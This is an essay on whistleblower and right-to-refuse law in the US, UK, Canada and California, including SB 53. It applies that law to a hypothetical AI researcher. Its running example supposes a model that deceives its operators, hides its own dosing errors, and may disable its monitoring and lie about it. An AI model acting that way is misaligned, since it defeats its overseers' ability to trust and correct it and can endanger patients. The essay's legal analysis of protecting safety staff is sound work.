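A worker who stops work or withholds approval because of a hazard must also act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same circumstances must conclude that the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that there is too little time to eliminate the danger without refusing. Where possible, the worker must also have told the railroad about the hazard and that they intended to refuse unless it was fixed.

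Unlike OSHA's general regulation, the railroad law does not specify who must be in danger. The danger in its approval clause presumably includes danger to passengers and train crews, because an inspector who finds a cracked rail will usually not be on the next train.

The condition about time also differs, because it depends on whether anybody could remove the danger in time without the refusal, not on whether the worker could have called OSHA. An inspector can easily meet this condition if a train is due in an hour and only the inspector's approval is missing.

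An inspector who withholds approval can disrupt a railroad's business much more than the workers in *Whirlpool* could disrupt a factory by staying off a dangerous screen, and so has more power over the employer. If a railroad's procedures require an inspector's approval before trains may run, a refusal keeps the track closed until the railroad repairs it or finds another inspector who will approve it. The clause does not forbid the railroad to look for another inspector, but Congress was willing to protect a refusal that might stop trains.

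But Congress limited this right to a small group. A ticket clerk who notices a cracked rail can report it, but does not approve track for use and so cannot withhold approval. Security guards, even those who protect passengers, can report hazards but have neither right to refuse. OSHA's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)* has a nearly identical approval clause for public transit workers.

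Railroad workers can also enforce their rights more easily than workers who rely on section 11(c) of the general safety law. They have 180 days to complain, compared with 30. If the Secretary of Labor has not made a final decision within 210 days, they can sue the railroad in federal court themselves and ask for a jury. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, along with back pay, interest and legal costs, and may receive up to $250,000 in punitive damages. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

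The railroad and trucking laws also make it easier for workers to prove their case. As the Tenth Circuit explained in Maddin's case, the worker only has to show that the protected act was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. Even under this rule, Maddin waited more than seven years after TransAm fired him for the court to rule in his favor.

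### The chef and the chicken

Britain's general employment law protects employees who refuse work to keep others safe. Under section 100(1)(e) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, it is automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly because they took, or proposed to take, "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from a danger. The employee must have reasonably believed the danger to be "serious and imminent". Section 44 gives similar protection against punishments short of dismissal. Employees have these rights from their first day, while most other claims of unfair dismissal require a minimum period of service.

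Mr Masiak had worked as a chef for City Restaurants for just over a month when he refused to cook some partially defrosted chicken, which he thought might be a hazard to public health, and left the premises. When he claimed unfair dismissal, the employer argued that "other persons" in the Act meant other employees, not customers. An employment tribunal agreed, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal found no such limit in the Act or in the European workplace safety directive behind it, according to *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a report by the law firm Thompsons on this and another case.

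*Masiak v City Restaurants* establishes that an employee may act to protect the public, but the appeal tribunal sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the chicken was a serious and imminent danger or whether Masiak should win.

A later case about another chef settled what happens when the employer disagrees about the danger. Khaled Oudahar worked at a London health club, where a manager asked him three times to mop behind the kitchen's fryers. He refused each time, saying that maintenance work had left electric wires hanging out of the wall. The club investigated, believed a maintenance manager who said the area was safe, and dismissed Oudahar. A tribunal ruled for the club because the club sincerely believed there was no danger.

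The appeal tribunal reversed that ruling in 2011, in a judgment reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd*. A tribunal must first decide whether the employee reasonably believed in a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps. If so, it asks whether those steps were the main reason for the dismissal. The employer's opinion of the danger is irrelevant, because the law would protect very little if an employer could defeat a claim just by disagreeing. The appeal tribunal sent this case, too, back to the tribunal for a decision on the facts.

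The law gives employers some protection against reckless refusals. Tribunals judge whether a step was appropriate in all the circumstances, including what the employee knew and the advice available. An employer can also defend a dismissal by showing that the employee's steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed someone for taking them.

The European directive has a further limit that the British Act leaves out. It requires employers to let workers act against a danger to themselves or others when the workers cannot reach their immediate superior. Taken alone, that rule would not help a researcher whose manager is present and giving the order.

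### A danger that is everywhere

A worker who fears a danger to society has a harder case. Darren Rodgers operated a laser cutter in Leeds. In March 2020, shortly after the first Covid lockdown began, he texted his manager that he would stay away from work until the lockdown eased. One of his children had sickle cell anaemia, which made the virus especially dangerous, and another was a baby. His employer dismissed him the next month.

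The tribunal that heard Rodgers's claim found that he thought the danger was "all around" and did not believe his workplace in particular posed a serious and imminent danger. The workplace was about half the size of a football pitch and usually held no more than five people. Masks were available, and Rodgers had not complained about conditions there. He had also driven a friend to hospital while he was supposed to be isolating.

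Lord Justice Underhill (2022) upheld this result for the Court of Appeal in *Darren Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited*. The ruling concerns section 100(1)(d), which protects employees who leave a dangerous workplace, because Rodgers had dropped his claim under paragraph (e). But both paragraphs require the employee to reasonably believe there is a serious and imminent danger.

Parts of the judgment favor employees. Underhill thought workers who reasonably but mistakenly believe a danger exists should still be protected. He agreed with a lower judge's example of employees who flee a green gas that turns out to be harmless. He also said a danger at work can count even if the same danger exists on the bus or in the supermarket. He accepted that the risk of catching a disease could qualify in principle, so a danger can apparently be imminent even if the illness would take days to appear.

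However, a general warning of danger is not enough. The government had declared the coronavirus a "serious and imminent threat to public health", and Rodgers's lawyers first argued that this satisfied part of the test. The tribunal rejected the argument, and Underhill agreed. By the same reasoning, an AI company's warnings that the technology could cause human extinction would not prove that releasing a particular model poses a serious and imminent danger.

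*Rodgers* is a less reliable guide to where the danger must be. Paragraph (d) requires a danger at the workplace, because otherwise leaving would not help. Underhill noted that, according to an earlier appeal decision, there was no reason to limit paragraph (e) in the same way. That makes sense, because bad chicken is as dangerous to a customer who eats it at home as to one who eats it at the restaurant.

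### Why these refusals are easier to protect

Congress said the trucking law was meant to promote the safe operation of commercial vehicles, reduce dangers to drivers' health, and get companies to follow safety rules. These broad purposes do not explain why Congress protected drivers and not, say, chemists. The conditions in the statutes suggest some likely reasons.

Transport hazards are familiar. Mechanics know what happens when brakes fail, and detailed rules govern the condition of vehicles and tracks. A judge deciding months later whether a driver's fear was reasonable can look at the repair record and hear from someone who has seen the same fault before.

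The hazard is also in a particular truck, ship or stretch of track, so the employer can end the refusal by fixing it. This is presumably why all three statutes expect the worker to ask for a correction or give notice of the problem. No repair would satisfy a driver who wanted the company to stop using trucks altogether.

Finally, the task can quickly lead to injury without anyone else making a bad decision. If a truck's brakes fail after the driver pulls out, it can hit somebody. The people at risk cannot inspect the truck, and the driver may be the last person able to keep it off the road. Masiak's case was similar. He could point to specific chicken, the illness it might cause was well known, and the customers would have eaten it soon after he cooked it.

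### Signing the report and releasing the model

None of the US transport laws applies to an AI company, so they matter to the researcher in California only as possible models for a new law. The railroad clause on withholding approval is the closest model, because the researcher who is ordered to sign the safety report is, like a track inspector, being asked to vouch for something that other people will use.

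A law copied from that clause would protect the researcher only if evaluating models for safety were part of the job. Protection would also depend on what the signature does. If the company cannot release the model without it, refusing to sign is refusing to authorize the model's use. If the report only advises executives who can release the model anyway, the researcher is declining to endorse an opinion, an act the railroad clause does not mention.

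The researcher would then have to show an imminent danger of death or serious injury, which is much harder. A cracked rail can derail the next train, whereas a model that deceives its operators, as the tests show this one does, injures nobody until the model or a person using it does something harmful with that deception. Signing with a written dissent might again count as a reasonable alternative, but it would hardly count if the company planned to release the model regardless.

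The seaman's test would best suit a researcher who refuses to carry out the release itself. It covers any duty the employer orders, includes danger to the public, and does not require the danger to be imminent. The researcher would have to ask for a correction, such as a delay until somebody can explain the deception, but no one knows how long that would take. A shipping company can usually repair a faulty winch within days, whereas the AI company might for months have to do without the release or find somebody else to carry it out. That would give legislators a reason to hesitate before copying the test.

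The researcher might also obey only in part, releasing the model to a few testers when ordered to release it to everyone. Under the majority's reading in *TransAm*, this could count as refusing to carry out the task as ordered. Under Gorsuch's reading, the researcher would be using the company's model in a way the company had forbidden, and would have been better protected by doing nothing.

If the researcher worked in London, section 100(1)(e) could apply without any new law. After *Masiak*, the researcher could refuse in order to protect the public, and after *Oudahar*, the company could not win just by saying that it had reviewed the tests and thought the model safe. The researcher would still have to reasonably believe that the release was a serious and imminent danger. A general fear of advanced AI would probably not be enough, as Rodgers's general fear of the virus was not, and the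 unexplained deceptions would help the case only if they pointed to some particular harm.

Suppose a hospital will start using the model on Monday to calculate drug doses, and tests show the model hiding its own dosing errors. The researcher could identify the patients at risk, the injury they might suffer and the day the danger would begin. Refusing to release the model to the hospital would look much like the chef's refusal to cook the chicken.

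## How Canada settles a disputed refusal

Canadian law is meant to settle a disputed refusal while the worker still has the job. If the worker and the employer cannot agree on whether a task is dangerous, a government inspector investigates and decides, and the worker can usually stay away from the task in the meantime. In the American and British cases, the employer punished the worker first, and a court or tribunal judged the dispute months or years later.

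Each province has its own workplace safety law. A federal law, the Canada Labour Code, covers banks, airlines, railways, telecommunications companies, the federal public service and some other employers. These employers had about 1.4 million employees in late 2023, or 7.9 percent of the Canadian total, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026). An AI company in Toronto would normally come under Ontario's law.

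### From the supervisor to the inspector

Section 43 of Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) lets workers refuse a task if they have reason to believe that a machine or other thing they must use is likely to endanger them or another worker. They can also refuse because of the physical condition of the workplace or the risk of violence there. Unlike OSHA's regulation, the section does not require a fear of death or serious injury.

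Suppose a machinist in Ontario refuses to run a press because its guard keeps slipping. The machinist must promptly report the refusal to a supervisor, who must investigate at once with the machinist and a workers' representative present. The representative may be a member of the workplace safety committee, or a colleague chosen by the workers or their union for relevant knowledge, experience and training. The machinist waits in a safe place nearby until the supervisor finishes. According to the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work*, the labour ministry considers the machinist to be at work during this time and therefore owed normal pay.

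If the supervisor tightens a bolt and says the press is safe, the machinist can keep refusing, but now needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the danger continues. Someone from either side must then notify a government inspector. While they wait, the employer can give the machinist other reasonable work or, if that is not practicable, other directions. The guide includes no guarantee of pay for this period, so a machinist sent home might lose wages.

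The inspector consults both sides, decides whether the press is likely to endanger the machinist or anyone else, and gives the decision in writing. An inspector who finds a danger will typically order the employer to fix it. If the inspector finds no danger, the machinist has to go back to the press but can appeal to the Ontario Labour Relations Board. The employer may not punish the machinist for using this procedure. In a dispute about punishment, the employer has to prove it had another reason, whereas under section 11(c) of the US Act the worker has to prove retaliation.

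Under sections 128 and 129 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985), if an employee still refuses after the employer's investigation, two members of the workplace committee, one representing employees and one representing the employer, investigate and report to the employer. The employer then decides whether there is a danger. An employee who disagrees can continue to refuse, and the case goes to the federal labour program's head of compliance and enforcement. The head can decline to investigate a refusal that is trivial, in bad faith or better handled under another law, and the employee must then return to work.

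If the head finds a danger, the employee can stay away until the employer complies with the head's directions. If the head finds no danger, the employee must return to work and has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, but appealing does not restore the right to refuse.

The federal rules on pay are clearer than Ontario's. Unless an agreement provides otherwise, the employer must pay everyone affected by the stoppage until work resumes or the shift ends. It must also pay people due on the next shift unless it gives them at least an hour's notice to stay home. The employer can demand the money back only if, after all appeals, it turns out that the employee knew the refusal was unjustified.

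### Who does the task in the meantime

An employer can give the refused task to somebody else while the inspector investigates. In Ontario, it must first tell the replacement, in front of a workers' representative, that a colleague refused the task and why. The replacement has the same right to refuse. Under the federal Code, the replacement must also be qualified, and the employer must have reasonable grounds to believe that the work will not endanger them.

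Under the Canadian rule, a foreman who wanted to send two other men onto Whirlpool's mesh would have had to explain the refusal to them, and they might have refused too. The rule therefore gives a refusal some influence over the work without giving one employee a veto.

Ontario lets certain employees halt work, which the US Supreme Court was careful not to allow in *Whirlpool*. If an employer is breaking safety rules and any delay in controlling the danger could seriously endanger a worker, two certified members of the safety committee, one representing workers and one representing management, can order the employer to stop the work. The employer must obey immediately. If the two members disagree, an inspector decides. A single certified member can stop work only if the employer has accepted this arrangement or the labour board has imposed it. The board can revoke the certification of a member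 who uses the power recklessly or in bad faith.

### Danger that comes with the job

The federal Code does not let an employee refuse work if the danger is "a normal condition of employment", or if refusing would put another person's life, health or safety directly in danger. Ontario applies similar exceptions only to certain groups, including police officers, firefighters, prison staff, and people who work in hospitals or licensed medical laboratories. Quebec applies both to workers generally, while Saskatchewan specifies neither, according to HR Insider's *Limits on Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*.

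People hired to test dangerous AI models would mostly keep the right in Ontario, because software testers are not on the list. The federal exception could affect someone testing models for a bank or a government department. Provoking a model into dangerous behavior would be a normal part of that job, so the tester probably could not refuse just because the model might misbehave. But a failure in the barriers that contain the model would not be a normal part of the job. Likewise, a laboratory worker accepts the risk of handling pathogens, but not the risk of using a safety cabinet with faulty airflow.

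The exception for endangering others might apply to a tester who is the only person watching a model that could break into a hospital's computers, because walking out could put patients directly in danger. Refusing to begin a test is different. The company might argue that it would miss a dangerous flaw without the test, but the flaw would hurt people only if the company then chose to release the model untested.

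The bigger obstacle for most AI testers, though, is that the Ontario and federal rights cover only dangers to workers. British Columbia's broader regulation lets a worker refuse work that would create "an undue hazard to the health and safety of any person", as Mondaq's *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* quotes it. "Any person" seems to include the public.

### How often inspectors agree with the worker

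Few refusals reach an inspector, and inspectors reject most of them. An earlier federal review, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program*, counted these decisions under the Code:

| Fiscal year | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 35 | 73 |
| 2012–13 | 32 | 86 |
| 2013–14 | 31 | 65 |
| 2014–15 | 22 | 56 |
| 2015–16 | 4 | 17 |

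Officers found a danger in 124 of the 421 cases, or about 29 percent. The 73 percent fall in the last year came after Parliament rewrote the definition of danger in 2014 and gave workplace committees a larger role. The department had no data to explain the fall. Workers and employers may have settled more disputes themselves, or workers may have given up sooner.

Officials had quoted a lower success rate for refusals when they defended the changes. Kin Choi, who ran the federal labour program's compliance work, said that more than 80 percent of refusals over ten years had ended in a finding of no danger, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2013). Choi put the number of cases at 150 to 200 a year. Rodger Cuzner, an opposition member, thought it was about 100, which is closer to the later review's figures.

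A worker may have reason to complain even if an officer finds no danger. One official told Parliament that the 80 percent "weren't deemed illegitimate", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Officers sometimes found other safety problems when they investigated a refusal, but the department could not say how often.

The pandemic tested the system with a new, widespread danger. Ontario averaged fewer than four refusals a week in early 2020, then received 83 in one week in March, according to the Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears*. Canadian HR Reporter's *'When the requirements are not met, the issue will be treated as a complaint'* reported that by June the province's labour ministry had received almost 300 refusals and upheld one that concerned Covid. The ministry said employers often resolved workers' concerns without an order,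 so some of the other workers may have got what they wanted.

Global News (2020) found that Quebec had accepted 22 Covid refusals by then. The comparison with Ontario is only rough, because Quebec had a worse outbreak and its total number of refusals is not known. But the Star also reported that Ontario's ministry had quietly set up an internal committee to oversee its inspectors' enforcement. When a danger is new, an inspector's decision may depend a good deal on guidance from superiors.

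Workers may also hesitate to use the right at all. The Government of Manitoba's *Workplace Enforcement Activity* (2025) lists 10 refusals and 43 alleged reprisals in the province between April 2024 and mid-January 2025. Some or all of the alleged reprisals may have followed other safety complaints rather than refusals.

### Hilgert's case against the international standard

The international standard, Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), leaves out most of Canada's procedure. The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate rules for work. The convention, adopted in 1981, requires countries that ratify it to protect workers from "undue consequences" when they leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Workers must report the danger to their supervisor, and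 the employer cannot make them return while a serious and imminent danger continues. Each country decides which consequences are undue, and the convention does not require an inspector to settle the dispute.

In *Hazard or Hardship* (2013), the labour scholar Hilgert argues that this framework "fails workers seeking social justice by refusing unsafe work". He considers refusal a right of citizenship in the workplace. In his view, telling workers who dislike the risks to find another job is like telling citizens who dislike the government to move abroad. Workers who leave may escape the danger, but they lose their say over how the workplace is run.

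Several of his cases show how little a refusal can achieve. After Hurricane Katrina, an employer in New Orleans ordered private security guards to clear suspected vandals from an office tower. The guards asked for more training and bulletproof vests, and the employer fired them on the spot. Safety investigators dismissed their case. Duane Carlson, a cement truck driver in Minnesota, refused to drive until the company repaired his truck. A mechanic and the company's safety director had confirmed the problems, but the company did not call him back after a seasonal layoff, and he lost his lawsuit after five years.

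Richard Gizbert's case is closer to the AI researcher's. ABC News dismissed Gizbert, a correspondent in London, after he declined to report from a war zone shortly before the Iraq War. He won compensation for unfair dismissal, but not under the safety law. The appeal tribunal reasoned that he had never been in danger because he had stayed in London. On that reasoning, the safety law may protect workers who refuse dangerous work only if they are already in the dangerous place.

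The best reply to Hilgert is that a convention for countries with very different resources can only set a minimum, and that governments can go well beyond it, as Canada's procedure shows. His American cases are also weak evidence against Convention 155, because the United States has not ratified it. Hilgert could answer that North American practice influenced the global standard, so both have the same weaknesses.

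A defender could add that inspections protect more people than refusals do. Choi argued similarly in 2013 that officers busy with refusals had less time for prevention. According to Employment and Social Development Canada, federal officers found 12,494 violations through their own inspections in 2023–24 and 136 through complaints. But officers can only find violations of existing rules, and few rules govern the training of AI models.

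### A training run in Toronto

Suppose the researcher works in the company's Toronto office and refuses to start the model's next training run. The refusal would probably fail under Ontario's current law, as it would under OSHA's regulation, because the run does not endanger a worker. But suppose Ontario adopted British Columbia's wording and protected refusals of work that endangers "any person".

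The researcher would report the refusal to the manager, who would have to investigate with a workers' representative present. A safety committee member who usually deals with fire exits and office chairs might have little to contribute, but if the workers could choose the representative, they could send a colleague who understands the test results. The dispute might end there if the manager agreed to run the model on isolated computers or to wait for more tests.

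If the manager insisted on starting the run, the researcher could continue to refuse, and somebody would call the ministry. In the meantime, the company could have the researcher study the model's deceptions, useful work that the researcher might gladly do. It could also ask a colleague to start the run that afternoon, but the colleague would first have to be told that the researcher had refused because the model deceives its operators and nobody can explain why. If the colleague started it anyway, the run might be well under way before the inspector arrived, although an order could still stop it.

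The inspector would then have to decide whether the run was likely to endanger anyone, probably without any training for that question. Federal inspectors already struggle with complicated workplaces. About 90 officers and investigators enforce the federal Code across the country. People interviewed for Employment and Social Development Canada's 2026 review said investigators' training was too basic and lacked content on particular industries. A few interviewees wanted the law to address new hazards from technologies such as AI, but inspectors would still need much more training to evaluate a model.

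Ontario's Act partly solves this problem. An inspector can bring experts, demand documents, and make the employer pay for tests by a specialist whose qualifications the inspector specifies. The ministry would still have to find a specialist who could examine an unreleased model and did not depend on its developer for work.

Even a good specialist would need a standard to apply. An inspector can compare a press with the rules on machine guards, but no similar rule sets how much unexplained deception is acceptable before a company trains a model further. The specialist might report that nobody knows whether the run is dangerous. With that answer, the researcher would probably have to start the run, because Ontario's inspector has to decide whether harm is "likely".

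## Refusing unlawful orders: California law and the federal AI whistleblower bill

A worker who refuses an illegal order has to show only that the work would break the law, not that it is dangerous. California protects such refusals in every industry. Until recently this protection did little for AI researchers, because hardly any law governed how companies trained or released their models. But SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to follow the safety policies they publish. An order to ignore such a policy may therefore be illegal, and a researcher may be able to refuse it.

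### One test for disclosure, another for refusal

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower law. Subdivision (b) protects an employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe violates a law or regulation. Subdivision (c) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation", but it does not mention the employee's belief.

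Suppose a bookkeeper thinks a payment to a supplier is an illegal kickback, tells the finance director so, and refuses to send the money. A court later finds that an obscure exemption made the payment legal. If the company fired the bookkeeper for telling the director, the bookkeeper can still win. Subdivision (b) uses a reasonable-belief test, which protects a mistaken worker if a reasonable person in the same position could have believed the same thing. If the company fired the bookkeeper for refusing to send the money, the bookkeeper loses, because subdivision (c) uses an actual-violation test, which protects a refusal only if the task would in fact have broken the law.

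This reading of subdivision (c) comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a case about septic tanks.

### Nejadian and the septic tanks

Patrick Nejadian was a chief environmental health specialist in a county program that dealt with private wells and septic systems. After a wildfire destroyed homes in Tujunga Canyon, the county decided to let owners rebuild with their old septic systems. Nejadian thought the systems should meet current standards. He testified that the director of environmental health, Angelo Bellomo, told him to disregard some requirements of "the Code" and approve a contractor's requests. Nejadian declined, and other managers approved the requests.

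Nejadian's performance ratings for 2010 fell. His supervisor wrote that he had kept arguing about the plumbing code after the county's lawyers agreed to a new interpretation. He repeatedly asked to leave the program. He turned down one transfer offer, and the county did not move him until 2014. He sued for discrimination, and in the middle of the trial he added a claim about his refusals. The jury awarded him almost $300,000 for retaliation over the refusals and a complaint of age discrimination. The trial judge cut about $40,000 from the award, and the Court of Appeal then threw out both claims.

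The trial judge had given the jurors the text of the plumbing rules and let them decide whether the approvals would have broken them. According to the Court of Appeal, the judge should have decided that. It divided a refusal case as follows:

- The worker must identify the specific activity and the specific statute, rule or regulation that it would violate.
- The judge decides whether the activity would violate that rule.
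- If it would, the jury decides whether the worker refused to take part and whether the refusal contributed to the punishment.

Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" without naming a provision, and he described only two approvals in any detail. One was for a new spa at a house in Altadena. The plumbing code required septic systems to have room for extra drainage, and Nejadian wanted tests to prove that this one did. But he offered no evidence that the spa would affect the drainage, and the contractor had written that it would not. The code also let the county make the "minimum necessary" exceptions for buildings lost to fire. The court said Nejadian had to show that this exception did not apply.

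The other approval was for a homeowner, Duncan Baird, who wanted to reuse his old septic systems. The county's records showed a two-bedroom house, but the county accepted his word that there had been three bedrooms and an office, and excused him from a full feasibility study. Nejadian's lawyer argued that this broke the county's own guidelines for rebuilding after fires. The court replied that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so the law does not protect a worker who refuses to break them.

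The court left the division of work between judge and jury partly unclear. It wrote that "no findings of fact are needed" to decide whether an activity would break a rule. Yet it rejected the claim about the spa largely because a fact was missing, namely whether the spa would interfere with future drainage. The court did not explain who should settle such a fact when the evidence conflicts. That could matter a great deal in a case about AI, where the two sides may agree on what a rule requires but disagree about what the model can do.

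### Who should bear the risk of a legal mistake

The law could reasonably treat refusal more strictly than disclosure, since a mistaken refusal is more likely than a mistaken report to hold up lawful business. A worker who is unsure of the law can also disclose the problem instead of refusing.

But the actual-violation test puts the whole risk of unclear law on the worker, who may have an hour to decide and no lawyer to ask. An employer can usually get legal advice before it gives the order, as Los Angeles County did. The test is also harder on workers where the law is new, as it is for AI researchers, because no court has yet explained what the rules mean.

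A worker can reduce the risk by stating the legal objection before refusing. Nejadian had told Bellomo and other managers that their changes to the guidelines violated the county code. Under the current section 1102.5, a complaint like that can count as a disclosure, and the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the law was violated. But the trial judge let the jury decide only the claim based on Nejadian's refusals. Even a protected complaint would not stop an employer from punishing the refusal.

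Besides the laws on general workplace safety and transport, OSHA lists seven federal laws under which workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe violates the law in question, even if they are mistaken. The bookkeeper could win under such a rule if the law covered kickbacks. But each law protects refusals only within its own subject, whereas California's covers violations of any statute or regulation. The trucking law seems to protect drivers who reasonably fear an accident, but it seems to protect those who object that a trip is illegal only if the trip would actually break the law.

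The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who refuse to engage in a practice that the nuclear safety laws make unlawful, provided they have first identified the "alleged illegality" to the employer. The word "alleged" suggests that a worker need not be right, though the Act also uses the phrase "made unlawful", which suggests that the practice must actually be illegal. Telling the employer first gives it a chance to correct the problem or explain why the practice is legal.

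Section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the U.S. Code protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. People who want stronger AI whistleblower law often treat it as a model. Like California's subdivision (c), the clause does not mention whether the employee believes the order is unlawful, so on its wording alone it may not protect an employee who misreads the law.

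### What SB 53 adds for AI staff

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. The protections apply to a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

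The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules. The second is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

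- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that under these definitions a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and a danger to hundreds who would die in separate incidents might not either. An employee who sees that a model is dangerous usually cannot calculate how many people it would hurt, and may stay silent for fear of not meeting the threshold. The second item excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to commit, however large.

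It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, are not covered unless a court treats them as employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

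For employees who do qualify, the protection is fairly strong. They have the same favorable burden of proof as railroad workers and truck drivers. They can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case is pending, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's safety rules.

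The researcher in the running example, who has to sign a safety report, is probably a covered employee. But sections 1107 to 1107.2 protect only disclosure, not a refusal to start a training run, sign the report or release the model. They expressly leave intact section 1102.5, which does protect refusals.

### When breaking a safety framework breaks the law

SB 53 requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to qualify, but others have probably qualified since.

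The company must also "comply with" its framework. If it does not, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The court in *Nejadian* treated Los Angeles County's guidelines for rebuilding after fires as internal procedures, whereas a company that breaks its AI framework violates a state statute.

Suppose the researcher's company promises in its framework that it will not release a model that has deceived its operators until an outside evaluator has reviewed the safeguards. No outside evaluator has seen the new model, but the manager orders the researcher to release it on Friday. The researcher refuses, and the company fires the researcher. The argument for protection would run as follows:

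1. The company is a large frontier developer, so section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires it to comply with its framework.
2. Releasing the model on Friday would break the promise about outside review.
3. The release would therefore violate section 22757.12(a), which is a state statute.
4. By declining to release the model, the researcher refused to take part in an activity that would violate a state statute, and section 1102.5(c) protects that refusal.
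5. The judge would compare the order with the framework. If the release would have broken the promise, a jury would decide whether the refusal contributed to the dismissal.

On disclosure, LawAI argues that any employee may report a breach of the framework under section 1102.5 because the framework is legally binding. The same logic should extend to refusal, since subdivision (c) covers violations of the same kinds of law as subdivision (b). The researcher would not need to be a covered employee or to show that anyone would have died. California's SB 497 would also help, because it makes courts presume that a punishment within 90 days of a protected act was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

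The researcher would be suing over the dismissal, and the company's breach of its framework would be only part of the proof. The company might object that only the attorney general can sue over a broken framework, but that limit applies to the $1 million penalty.

A better defense would be that the release did not break the framework. A company might promise only to "consider" outside review, or let its chief executive approve exceptions. The researcher, like Nejadian, would then have to prove that the exception did not apply. The two sides might also dispute the facts. For example, if the promise covered only models that can help make a biological weapon, the judge might have to decide whether this model can.

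The company could also change the framework. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and explain a material change, so the company could drop the promise on Thursday, release the model on Friday and announce the change three weeks later. The researcher could argue that the company must comply with the published framework, which still contained the promise on Friday. The statute could mean either the published framework or the changed one, and under an actual-violation test the researcher would have to guess which reading a judge would choose.

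The broader weakness is that each company writes its own promises. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but leaves most of the answers to the company. The less specific and demanding the promises are, the fewer orders staff may refuse, and if a company promises little, they may refuse almost none. Some companies may respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

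### The three tasks under California law

A release is the easiest of the three tasks to challenge, because SB 53 also sets some requirements that do not depend on the framework. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The researcher could refuse to release the model without this report, but once the company published it, the researcher would have to carry out the release or find another objection. The rule would not stop a limited release to testers, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation as deployment.

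It is harder to show that the order to start the next training run is illegal. Under SB 53, a company's framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. If the company had promised to pause training when a model deceived its operators, the order could be illegal. But SB 53 does not require that promise, and without it the researcher has no violation to point to.

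SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The company that Bullock and Arnold imagined, which misstated its test results in public, would now be breaking California law, and its staff could refuse to write the statement. The researcher's safety report, however, gives the results accurately. The researcher disputes only its conclusion that the model is safe enough, and the law excuses a statement that a company made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Experts can reasonably disagree about what unexplained deception means, so the law probably wouldn't protect a refusal to sign.

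The company might also have to report the deceptions themselves. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A model's deception counts if the model used it to undermine the company's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. So if the researcher's team had set out to make the model lie, the company might have nothing to report. But if the model had disabled its monitoring during routine work and lied about it, a manager who ordered the researcher to hide the incident from the state could be giving an illegal order.

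### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law yet protects AI whistleblowers specifically. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors.

The bill protects people who disclose an "AI violation". The term covers any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Separately, the bill protects people who disclose security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology.

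The second definition would let employees report a danger that no law forbids, and it has no threshold of 50 victims. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying similar words to federal employees have not required an imminent catastrophe. Unlike SB 53, the bill also covers contractors and former employees.

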